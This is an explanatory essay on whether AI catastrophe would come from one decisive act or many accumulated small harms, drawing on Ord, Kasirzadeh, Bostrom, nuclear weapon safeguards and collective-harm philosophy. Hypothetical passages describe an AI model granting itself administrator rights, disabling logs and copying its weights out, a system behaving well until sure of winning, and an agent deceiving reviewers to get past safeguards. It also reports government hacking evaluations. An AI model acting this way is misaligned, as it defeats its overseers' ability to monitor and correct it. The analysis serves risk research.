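# Single decisive acts and accumulated small acts as routes to AI catastrophe

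## What separates a decisive act from an accumulation

An artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe is a disaster affecting a whole society or the world, in which AI systems are a main cause. In some scenarios, a single action does the damage. For example, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with little supervision) gains control of an automated biology laboratory, makes a highly contagious pathogen and releases it. In others, the damage builds up through many actions that each matter little. For example, banks, ministries, newspapers and armies hand a few more decisions to AI systems every year. Each handover saves money and does little harm, but after two decades people can no longer run these institutions or correct their mistakes.

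Releasing the pathogen is a decisive act because, given the state of the world at that moment, it is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. The handovers do cumulative harm, meaning that many actions together cause a catastrophe, though none would alone. A reviewer who stops every dangerous action would stop the release but might approve every handover.

### Ord's definition and Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

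Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known account of catastrophe as a single moment. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent tyranny. In the second chapter, he reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive event, not a combination of events whose sum is bad. He grants that many smaller failures could also end terribly, for example if people went on hurting one another or wasted the future without doing anything good with it, but he would not call that outcome a catastrophe.

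This is a choice of words, and it leaves open how many actions lead up to the decisive moment. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord, who dates the catastrophe in climate change and other delayed processes to "the point of no return", which may come long before the worst suffering. Many small steps can lead to such a point.

Nuclear weapons threaten a sudden disaster and are in the hands of a few powerful actors, while climate change results from the combined small effects of everyone's choices. Ord also expects the new threats, above all biotechnology and AI, to resemble nuclear weapons. But *The Precipice* mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, though Ord finds it less plausible than an AI system seizing control.

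*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, draws this contrast explicitly for AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk from superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) lies in "abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh treats Ord as a leading voice for the decisive view, though this reading fits Ord's forecast better than his definition. Kasirzadeh argues only that nobody has shown an inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible, not that it is the likelier one.

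### A working test

Kasirzadeh's hypotheses describe whole histories, so sorting single actions requires a narrower test. This test counts an outcome as a catastrophe if its harm reaches a chosen level, C. An act's own harm, written h(a | w), is the difference in harm between the future in which act a happens and the future in which it does not, both starting from w, the world just before the act.

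An act a is decisive if h(a | w) ≥ C. A set of acts does cumulative harm if each act's harm is below C but the harm of the whole set, measured against a world where none of the acts happens, is at least C.

Whether an act is decisive depends on C, the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a much lower threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as several million deaths. A bomb that kills five million people in one city is therefore a decisive act by Chin's standard, but only one of about 240 equal contributions needed to reach Bostrom's death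 toll.

That arithmetic also shows that an act can cross Bostrom's threshold without being decisive. The 240th bomb pushes the total past the threshold, but it kills five million people, the same number as the bomb before it.

The phrase "just before the act" matters because the same act can do far more harm in some circumstances than in others. Ord describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which US warships were trying to force to the surface on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and refused. In a quieter month the torpedo would have destroyed some ships, but that week US forces were one step short of nuclear war and had plans only for a full-scale one. Most of the harm would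 have come from other people's reactions, which count as part of an act's harm when existing plans and alerts have already made them likely. Such reactions are rarely certain, so often we can only estimate the probability that an act would prove decisive. Ord puts the chance that the crisis as a whole would have escalated to nuclear war between the superpowers at 10 to 50 percent.

### Hard cases

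Suppose that ten disruptions hit a country's power, payment and hospital systems, that each would do one unit of harm to a healthy society, and that C is 100 units. The first nine do nine units of harm and use up all the spare capacity. The tenth is no larger, but the systems now fail together and the harm is 150 units. By the test, the tenth disruption is a decisive act. This is awkward because, under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the build-up always ends in a triggering event, so the test, read literally, would count every accumulation of that kind as a decisive act.

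We can resolve this by applying the test twice, to the world just before the act and to the world before the series began. The tenth disruption reaches C in the worn-down society but does only one unit of harm in the healthy one, so it is a trigger whose effect depends on the other nine. A pathogen able to kill billions would reach C in both. Triggers vary in size. The one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a coordinated cyberattack on power grids across three continents, would do grave harm to a healthy society too. As resilience falls, more events can act as triggers, until an ordinary accident or a bad storm is enough. At that point, blocking any one trigger would delay the catastrophe only briefly.

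Long preparation raises a different difficulty. An AI agent might spend a year collecting passwords, money and extra copies of itself, then shut down the power grid and lock out the operators in one hour. The final hour reaches C, but the same commands would have failed a year earlier because the agent lacked access. The two runs of the test therefore give the same results as they do for the tenth disruption. But the earlier disruptions damaged society, while the agent's preparations did almost no damage and expanded its own access and resources. An investigator would look for evidence of the disruptions in the condition of hospitals and grids, and of the preparations in the agent's accounts and permissions.

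Nuclear weapons also combine accumulation with a decisive act, which is why the literature uses them as an example of both. Ord uses them as the model of sudden catastrophe, while Kasirzadeh compares their steady spread to an accumulation in which each addition raises the danger slightly. Both are right, because governments build up an arsenal over decades but can launch it in minutes.

The release of an AI model is hard to classify. If a company publishes a model, people use it a billion times, and some of those uses each do slight harm, that could count as one act or a billion. The most workable approach is to count decisions. The company makes one, and its release of the model was decisive if withholding it would have prevented a total harm above C. Each user also makes a separate decision, but none of those causes harm close to C. Both counts are correct, and which one to use depends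 on whether a safeguard is aimed at the company or at users.

The verdict on the company can change if a competitor would have released an equivalent model a month later, because withholding would then have prevented only a month's harm. The verdict also depends on whether the company can reverse its choice. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, so in effect it decides every day whether to keep the model available. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody can recall them.

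Bostrom's picture of invention raises the same problem of counting. He compares it to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a new idea that humanity can't put back. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. Bostrom's account suggests that this discovery is not a decisive act, even though hundreds of people would go on to destroy a city each. Szilard could keep quiet, but advances in physics would soon put the idea within reach of any inventive student, so his silence would only delay the outcome.

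### Number, speed and intent

Discussions of the two routes often conflate how many acts it takes, how fast the harm arrives, and whether anyone intends the result. Kasirzadeh's definitions tie number to speed, because the decisive events are abrupt and the disruptions build up over time. But number and speed don't always go together. Automated trading programs can drive a market down within minutes through thousands of ordinary sales. A single act can also do its harm slowly. Ord's example, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. Nobody would suffer when the decision was made, but Ord would still count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential lay far above its present state. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child.

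Intent varies independently of both. Bostrom recounts the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. US scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the reaction, and it added more than the other did. Fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The harm was far below any plausible C, but it came from one act and went well beyond what anyone had planned.

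Chin separates some of these questions by describing AI risks along seven dimensions. These include intent, "polarity", which distinguishes harm from a single agent from harm that arises between several, and "linearity", which distinguishes a straight causal chain from feedback loops and cascades. Speed is not among the seven, although Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Polarity depends on the number of agents, so it does not distinguish one agent taking a single decisive step from one agent taking ten thousand small ones. Classifying cases by both intent and number of acts gives the second case its own category.

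| | Someone intends the total result | Nobody intends the total result |
|---|---|---|
| One act | An AI agent releases a pathogen able to kill billions | An AI-run physics experiment starts a destructive reaction that nobody foresaw |
| Many acts | One AI agent gathers money, access and influence in small steps that serve a plan | Thousands of organisations each hand a few more decisions to AI systems until people cannot take them back |

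The lower left cell is patient accumulation, in which one agent, or copies that share its goal, commits many small acts that together serve a plan. The lower right cell is unplanned aggregate harm, which no agent intends or coordinates. Classification depends on whether an agent intends the total harm. In "easy nukes", every bomber intends to commit mass murder by destroying a city, but none of them need want civilisation to fall, so by Bostrom's threshold its fall would be unplanned aggregate harm.

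### The same division outside AI

Bostrom drew this division for technology in general, not AI in particular. It is part of his hypothesis that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. In the present order, as he describes it, states have limited means of preventing crime in advance, the world has limited means of solving global problems together, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

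Two of Bostrom's four types of technological vulnerability, Type-2a and Type-2b, match these routes most closely. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, as when a nuclear first strike would leave the attacker nearly unharmed. In Type-2b, "no such actor need exist", because a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive than the real one, in which ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. Some researchers call these two kinds of threat "concentrated" and "diffuse".

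Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its first use brings disaster. Type-1, or "easy nukes," includes both routes because it applies when causing extreme harm is moderately easy or when causing moderate harm is extremely easy. A five-person team that works for a year on a pathogen could kill billions with one release, whereas if each bomb destroys one city, devastation takes hundreds of bombers.

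Bostrom's types also differ in which motives matter. If one act is enough, a single person with very unusual values endangers everyone. Slight damage by separate people adds up only when ordinary motives such as money, status and convenience lead a large share of them to cause it. Bostrom notes that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive a car or cut down a tree did so. Unplanned aggregate harm from AI should therefore depend more on common incentives than on rare malice. Patient accumulation fits neither pattern, because one agent with many copies could take the place of many separate people. None of the four types describes an actor that starts without the power to devastate civilisation and acquires it in small steps.

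## How one act could be enough, and how nuclear weapons are guarded against one

Few actions can cause a catastrophe by themselves, because most powerful systems are hard to reach, hard to operate or quick to repair. For an AI agent's act to be decisive, the agent needs access to something with very large effects and the ability to use it. The effects must also happen too fast for anyone to correct and be irreversible. A safeguard that reliably blocks any one of these conditions prevents the catastrophe.

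### What a decisive act needs

An agent can be given access to a system or can break into it. An electricity company might let an AI agent open and close the circuit breakers on its network, so that it can balance supply and demand without waiting for staff. An agent without that permission would have to break into the control systems, perhaps after months of preparation. The damage an agent could do depends on how much relies on the system. An agent that controlled one substation could black out a town, while one that controlled software shared by hundreds of electricity companies could black out much of a continent.

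An intruder in a power station's control network still has to work out which command moves which valve and which commands the protective equipment will block. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated industrial control network called Cooling Tower to measure this skill. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and no earlier model had completed it.

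Even a skilled attack is not decisive if people can repair the damage in time. In December 2015, hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. An attack that wrecked large transformers would be much harder to repair, because manufacturers build them to order and often need more than a year. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a software flaw with the months a utility needs to recover. The article presents the views of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment to utilities and so has a commercial interest in raising alarm. Exploiting one flaw also falls far short of bringing down a grid.

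A country can eventually rebuild its grid, but it can't bring back people who died because water pumps and hospitals had no power. Even a long blackout is therefore decisive only if it kills enough people, or damages society badly enough, before the power returns.

An AI that seized the systems it runs on would prevent recovery more directly. Suppose an AI company uses its own model as a programmer and lets it change the software that manages the company's servers. The model gives itself administrator rights, turns off the logs and copies its weights to rented computers elsewhere. It had access from the start, the work takes only ordinary engineering skill, and the copying could finish overnight. In the morning, staff can shut down the company's servers but not the copies they can't find. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the seizure is a decisive act only if it makes a later catastrophe very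 likely, for example because the copies are capable enough to carry one out and nobody else can stop them.

The chance that an attempt meets all four conditions is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(access) × P(use | access) × P(outruns correction | access and use) × P(no way back | all three)

If each of the four factors were one in ten, the result would be one in 10,000. But these are conditional probabilities, and the conditions tend to occur together. An agent that can break into a grid probably understands its controls, and an agent that can choose freely among hundreds of targets would choose one that is slow to repair. If the first factor stayed at one in ten and the other three were each one half, the result would be one in 80.

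### The argument from the first critical attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure. After a rocket explodes, they find the fault and fix it in the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that this method fails for AI above some level of ability. A system above that level whose goals conflict with human survival would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

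Experience with weaker systems may not be enough to prepare for that attempt. Developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it kill its operators and then marking the result as wrong. They have to train it where they can survive a failure, and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where they can't. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only after that change. A weak system has no chance of overthrowing its developers, so they can infer little about a stronger one from the fact that the weak one doesn't try. A system that understands its training might also behave well only until it was almost certain to win, in which case its first openly hostile act would be the decisive one.

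Yudkowsky thinks delay helps only for a while, because about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks researchers with unlimited retries would solve the alignment problem within a century. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system can't kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it must never try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

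Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied in 2022 that researchers can still learn before their only critical attempt. They can deliberately produce deception in weaker models and see which methods detect it. Yudkowsky accepts that such experiments help, but doubts that researchers will foresee every important fault or that their remedies will still work on a far more capable system. He and Christiano therefore disagree about how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones.

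The sharpness of the threshold also matters. If AI systems' ability to do harm rises slowly, the first serious failure might kill thousands of people but give everyone else a warning. If that ability rises quickly, or if systems hide their intentions well, there may be no smaller failure before a catastrophe. Neither side can settle this by studying present models, since both expect those models to be below the threshold.

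### Decisive strategic advantage

The argument assumes that one system could defeat everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a leading project gains this advantage depends on its head start and on the speed of progress. If ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every two years, a six-month lead puts the leader about 19 percent ahead, but if it doubles every week, the same lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 67 million.

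A decisive strategic advantage, which is a position, can exist without a decisive act, which is an event, and vice versa. An agent that releases a pathogen able to kill billions doesn't need an advantage over anyone afterwards. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could fail several times and still win, because nobody would be strong enough to stop it between attempts.

An actor with such an advantage may not use it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that it could have tried to impose a world government by threatening or carrying out nuclear strikes, but did not. He suggests that human leaders hold back because they doubt they would succeed, dislike risking everything on one gamble and need the support of many other people. An AI system might have none of these reasons to hold back.

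### Factories, rivals and holding on to power

Critics doubt that even a very intelligent system could act so decisively, because it would depend on slow physical work. Yudkowsky has imagined an agent that orders DNA by email and pays an unsuspecting person to mix the resulting proteins, which then build microscopic machines. Any of these steps might fail in the laboratory, and cells and chemical reactions take time however fast the agent thinks. AI systems also need electricity, spare parts and people to repair their servers, so an agent that wanted to survive would have to replace those people before killing them. These objections are strong today, but they weaken as companies automate laboratories and factories. The need for people also wouldn't deter an agent that does not care whether it survives.

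Rival AI systems might also help defend against an attack by one model. If several companies have models of similar ability, the others can search for intrusions, repair software flaws and help design vaccines. That makes it less likely that one model gains a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals are less useful against a single destructive act, because an attacker needs only one important target that defenders failed to protect in time. They would also be poor defenders if they were copies of the attacking model or had learned the same faults in training.

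Another objection is that a successful attack may not bring lasting control. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB, and they sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days as crowds resisted and military units refused to attack them. An AI system that took over a government's computers would likewise need people, or enough robots, to keep carrying out its orders. This objection is persuasive against scenarios in which one intrusion brings permanent rule, but it doesn't apply to purely destructive attacks, which don't require anyone's obedience afterwards.

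### What the Zero Energy test shows

Recent evidence mainly concerns access and skill. In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the results of its hardest test of hacking ability so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in all 23 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

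Progress had been fast. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. So a lead of a few months was the difference between failing every attempt at this test and passing every attempt, which gives some support to Bostrom's concern about leads.

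The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in public versions, and the network had automated defences but no security staff watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, as if an attacker had already broken into part of the network. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of their abilities.

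The test shows that an AI model can turn a foothold into control of a well-protected network by finding a route nobody had prepared for it. AISI says this supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones.

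None of this is evidence of a decisive act. With no defenders responding, Zero Energy could not show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do damage faster than people could repair it. The simulated company did commercial research, so losing control of its network would not endanger a society. The testers also chose the goal, so the runs do not show whether a model would attempt such an attack unprompted. They do weaken the reassuring belief that AI systems lack the skill to get into well-defended networks.

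### Goldsboro and the 1968 limits

Governments have guarded against a single disastrous event involving nuclear weapons for decades. An accident on 24 January 1961 shows why they needed better safeguards. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, and it came down almost undamaged. The other hit the ground at high speed and broke apart.

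The fall had set off much of the arming sequence in the bomb with the parachute, as a deliberate drop would have done. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", remained. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have bypassed the switch and caused a nuclear explosion. Searchers found the other bomb's switch in the "armed" position, apparently because of the impact, but the crash had also wrecked parts that the bomb needed to detonate.

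*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) traces how US safety requirements for nuclear weapons changed after accidents. Many early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which crews could keep apart from the explosives until flight. Later designs sealed the two together, so an accident could involve a complete weapon. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968 scattered radioactive material, though neither caused a nuclear explosion.

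On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent numerical limits to the Atomic Energy Commission. They apply before a weapon receives its "prearm" signal, such as the acceleration of a missile launch:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

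Wolfgang states the criteria for a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* gives four kilotons for a related safety test, about two million times too high.

### Independent devices, locks and second people

Engineers could not confirm by testing that a single safety device fails only once in a million accidents. Wolfgang estimates that they would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons programme would ever make. Designers instead put separate safety systems in series. If two systems each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. A third such system lowers the rate to one in a billion.

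This protection depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 produces a kind of heat that defeats both at once. Then, however well each system performs in other accidents, the chance of a double failure is slightly above one in 10,000, about a hundred times the limit.

Designers use parts that work in different ways so that their failures are more likely to be independent. Barriers and switches isolate the firing circuits from stray energy. A "strong link" is a safety device built to keep working through a crash or fire, and it opens only for a signal unlike anything that nature or ordinary machinery produces. For example, designers avoid using 440-volt three-phase power as the signal because it is a common commercial supply. A "weak link" is a part essential for detonation that should fail before the strong link does in a fire, leaving the weapon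 unable to detonate.

Besides those devices, which guard against accidents, other measures guard against misuse. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. Many weapons also have permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The crews guarding the weapons do not hold the codes, so thieves or a rebellious unit that took a warhead could not use it. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons stationed in Europe.

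A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so one person could still start a nuclear war. The two-person rule and the codes ensure that such an order is genuine and that nobody lower in the chain of command acts alone, but they provide no check on whether the order is wise.

Rowan's *A Perfect Record* notes that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident and that nobody has launched one without authority, but adds that the risk can never be eliminated. This record is not enough to confirm that the weapons meet Walske's limits. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, and even if each had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing none.

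### Where the precedent fails for AI

Parts of this approach carry over to AI. A company can require two people to approve any change to the servers that run its models, keep the necessary passwords away from the models, and design control systems to shut down safely if someone tampers with them. These measures work best where dangerous acts are few and easy to list in advance, as they are for warheads.

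The United States has a few thousand warheads, each held by people who know where it is. AI models run in enormous numbers of copies, and each copy may take thousands of actions a day. Warheads are handled rarely enough that a second person can check each time, but people can't check every command from every copy. A company therefore has to decide in advance which commands to check, and it may overlook one that becomes dangerous only in unusual circumstances.

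A warhead design also stays much the same for decades, so engineers can study how its parts behave in a fire. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Engineers can partly calculate a one-in-a-million limit for a warhead from the melting points and electrical properties of its components, but there is no accepted theory of AI behaviour from which to calculate such a limit for a model.

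The most serious difference is that an AI agent, unlike a warhead, might plan how to get past its safeguards. Lightning or fire would defeat a warhead's safety devices only by chance, such as by matching the exact pattern that opens a strong link or exposing a fault that two devices share. An AI agent might look for such openings deliberately. It could find the password, deceive the second person, or wait for a night when the usual reviewer is away. Multiplying the small probabilities that each barrier fails would then no longer be valid, because the agent would choose the moment when the barriers were most likely to fail together.

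## How small harms add up when nobody plans them

Unplanned aggregate harm comes from many ordinary acts, such as replacing an experienced clerk with an AI system. This leaves no single event to prevent, unlike nuclear safeguards, which target an event that engineers can describe in advance. The danger depends on how the harms combine, since a thousand small harms can be a thousand times as bad as one if they simply add up, or far worse if they compound each other.

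### Addition, thresholds and feedback

In the simplest case, the harms add up. Suppose that one million clinics use an AI system for diagnosis, and that its mistakes kill one extra patient per clinic every ten years. No clinic would notice, but there would be 100,000 extra deaths a year across all of them and five million in 50 years, which is a catastrophe by Chin's standard. Because this harm is proportional to the number of acts, it would fall by half if half the clinics stopped using the system. It also leaves evidence from the start, so a statistician who pooled the records of enough clinics could detect the extra deaths long before they reached the millions.

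Other harms stay hidden until they cross a threshold. Suppose that a region's power companies employ 100 engineers who can restart the grid by hand, and that a restart takes 40 of them. As AI takes over the routine work, one company or another cuts one of these posts each month. For 60 months nothing gets worse, because enough engineers remain to end any blackout within hours. The 61st cut leaves 39, and the next big blackout lasts for weeks. The companies could not have seen the danger in their records of past blackouts, but they could have seen it by counting the remaining engineers.

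With feedback, each harm makes the next one larger or harder to correct. Suppose that government offices share a set of records that AI systems both read and write, and each wrong entry leads to two more unless staff correct it first. If staff correct a share c of the errors, each error produces on average R = 2 × (1 − c) new ones. When staff correct 60 percent, R is 0.8, so 100 errors lead to 80 more, then 64, and the problem dies out after a total of 500 errors. When they correct only 40 percent, R is 1.2, so 100 errors lead to 120 more, then 144, and the twentieth round adds more than 3,800. A modest decline in checking can therefore turn a problem that would have died out into one that keeps growing. The AI systems could themselves cause that decline, because staff who rarely do the work unaided get worse at spotting mistakes.

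### Kahn's railway and Odum's marshes

The economist Alfred Kahn named this problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). His example was a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016). In good weather, many people went by car, bus or plane instead. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the travellers who had often used other transport.

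Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, and no single trip affected whether the line survived. The railway had to decide whether to run trains at all, and ticket sales did not measure how much people valued having a train available in a snowstorm. Kahn argued that if 100 customers each choose x, and the market responds with a change 100 times as large, those customers would not necessarily have voted for that change.

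Kahn proposed asking residents how much they would have pledged each year to keep the service. If 10,000 people would each have pledged $20 on top of their fares, and the line was losing $150,000 a year, closing it saved $150,000 a year but took away a service worth $200,000 a year to residents beyond what they paid in fares. Kahn had no such survey and relied on introspection, so it remains uncertain whether this closure was a mistake.

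Almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, according to the ecologist William Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Nobody planned this. Owners and local officials converted hundreds of small plots, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked. In Florida's Everglades, people added canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. Together these reduced the flow of water, worsened droughts and encouraged unusually hot fires. Odum could see no clear way to reverse the damage.

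Higher authorities exist partly to ask the larger question, but Odum observed that they often leave it to lower levels by default. Ruling on one plot of land is also politically easier than planning for a whole region. Similarly, a thousand government offices could each make a sensible decision to automate some of their work with AI, without anyone deciding whether the state should still be able to function if the AI systems fail.

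### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered contributions that, unlike an empty train seat or a drained plot, are too small for anyone to notice. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

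Parfit argues that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little suffering to each of a thousand people, which adds up to a lot. Parfit believed this but preferred a less controversial explanation, that each torturer knowingly joins a group that together inflicts great suffering. This principle covers only people who know the facts and expect enough others to act the same way, so it applies to the torturers but not to a shopkeeper who adopts an AI assistant without knowing what a million similar choices will do.

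Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, questions the appeal to groups. A torturer whose act makes no difference could deny belonging to the group that causes the pain. Many collective harms also involve no joint project. Millions of drivers contribute to climate change, but none drives in order to take part in it. Most unplanned aggregate harm from AI would also lack a joint project.

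In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) replies that individual acts matter because any of them might set off a large harm. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase adds one chicken. Likewise, a power company that doesn't know how many engineers the others have dismissed can't assume that its own cut is harmless. The calculation depends on customers not knowing how many others will buy. A customer who knew that 66 others would buy a chicken that day would know that a 67th purchase made no difference.

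The torture machine seems to have no such trigger, but Kagan argues that it must have at least one. If someone asks the victim "are you in pain?", the answer is no at setting zero and yes at setting 1,000. The answer must change at some setting, and Kagan concludes that the victim must feel a difference there. Nefsky and other critics object that this argument relies on disputed claims about vague words and about how reliably people report their experiences. A victim might give different answers at two settings that feel the same.

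In *Against the no-difference argument* (2023), Adam Elga avoids those disputes with a lottery. In a simple version, someone draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Under plan A, the machine runs one setting below that number, and under plan B it runs at the number itself. Whatever the draw, B is only one setting higher, so if a single step never makes the victim worse off, B should be no worse than A. But both plans give the same odds of each setting from 1 to 999. They differ only in that A has a one in 1,000 chance of no discomfort while B has the same chance of the worst setting, so B is plainly worse.

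So either some single step makes the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even if it is certain to make nobody worse off. In both cases the torturer's excuse fails. Elga leaves aside a different excuse, that the chance of making a difference is too small to matter. Kagan addresses that excuse with his calculation.

A safety reviewer could make the torturers' mistake without having any view on moral philosophy. A reviewer who approves every act with no noticeable effect would approve every turn of the switch, even in the Bad Old Days, when a single torturer made all thousand turns.

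### Kasirzadeh's causal model

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis relies mainly on feedback and thresholds. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to trace how small disruptions could end in collapse.

The process starts with disturbances from many different AI systems, such as a bug in one model or a flood of fake videos. These disturbances spread to connected systems, which may depend on the faulty model or train on data it has corrupted. One trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a market in much the same way.

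The disturbances then compound. Some errors grow as other AI systems build on them, and some effects strengthen their own causes. For example, a government expands AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.

Eventually society loses so much of its ability to correct itself that a modest shock makes it collapse suddenly. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries before that point, so a few good years would not prove that the danger had passed.

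The small harms have many sources, each affecting only part of society, and the danger comes from how their effects interact. In the usual picture of a hostile superintelligence, by contrast, one source of disruption reaches almost every important system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have used networks of household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Rival blocs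 led by the United States and China have split the world economy.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable markets crash. Riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information can't agree on what is happening. Hospitals and communication networks fail as the AI systems running them make more mistakes. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

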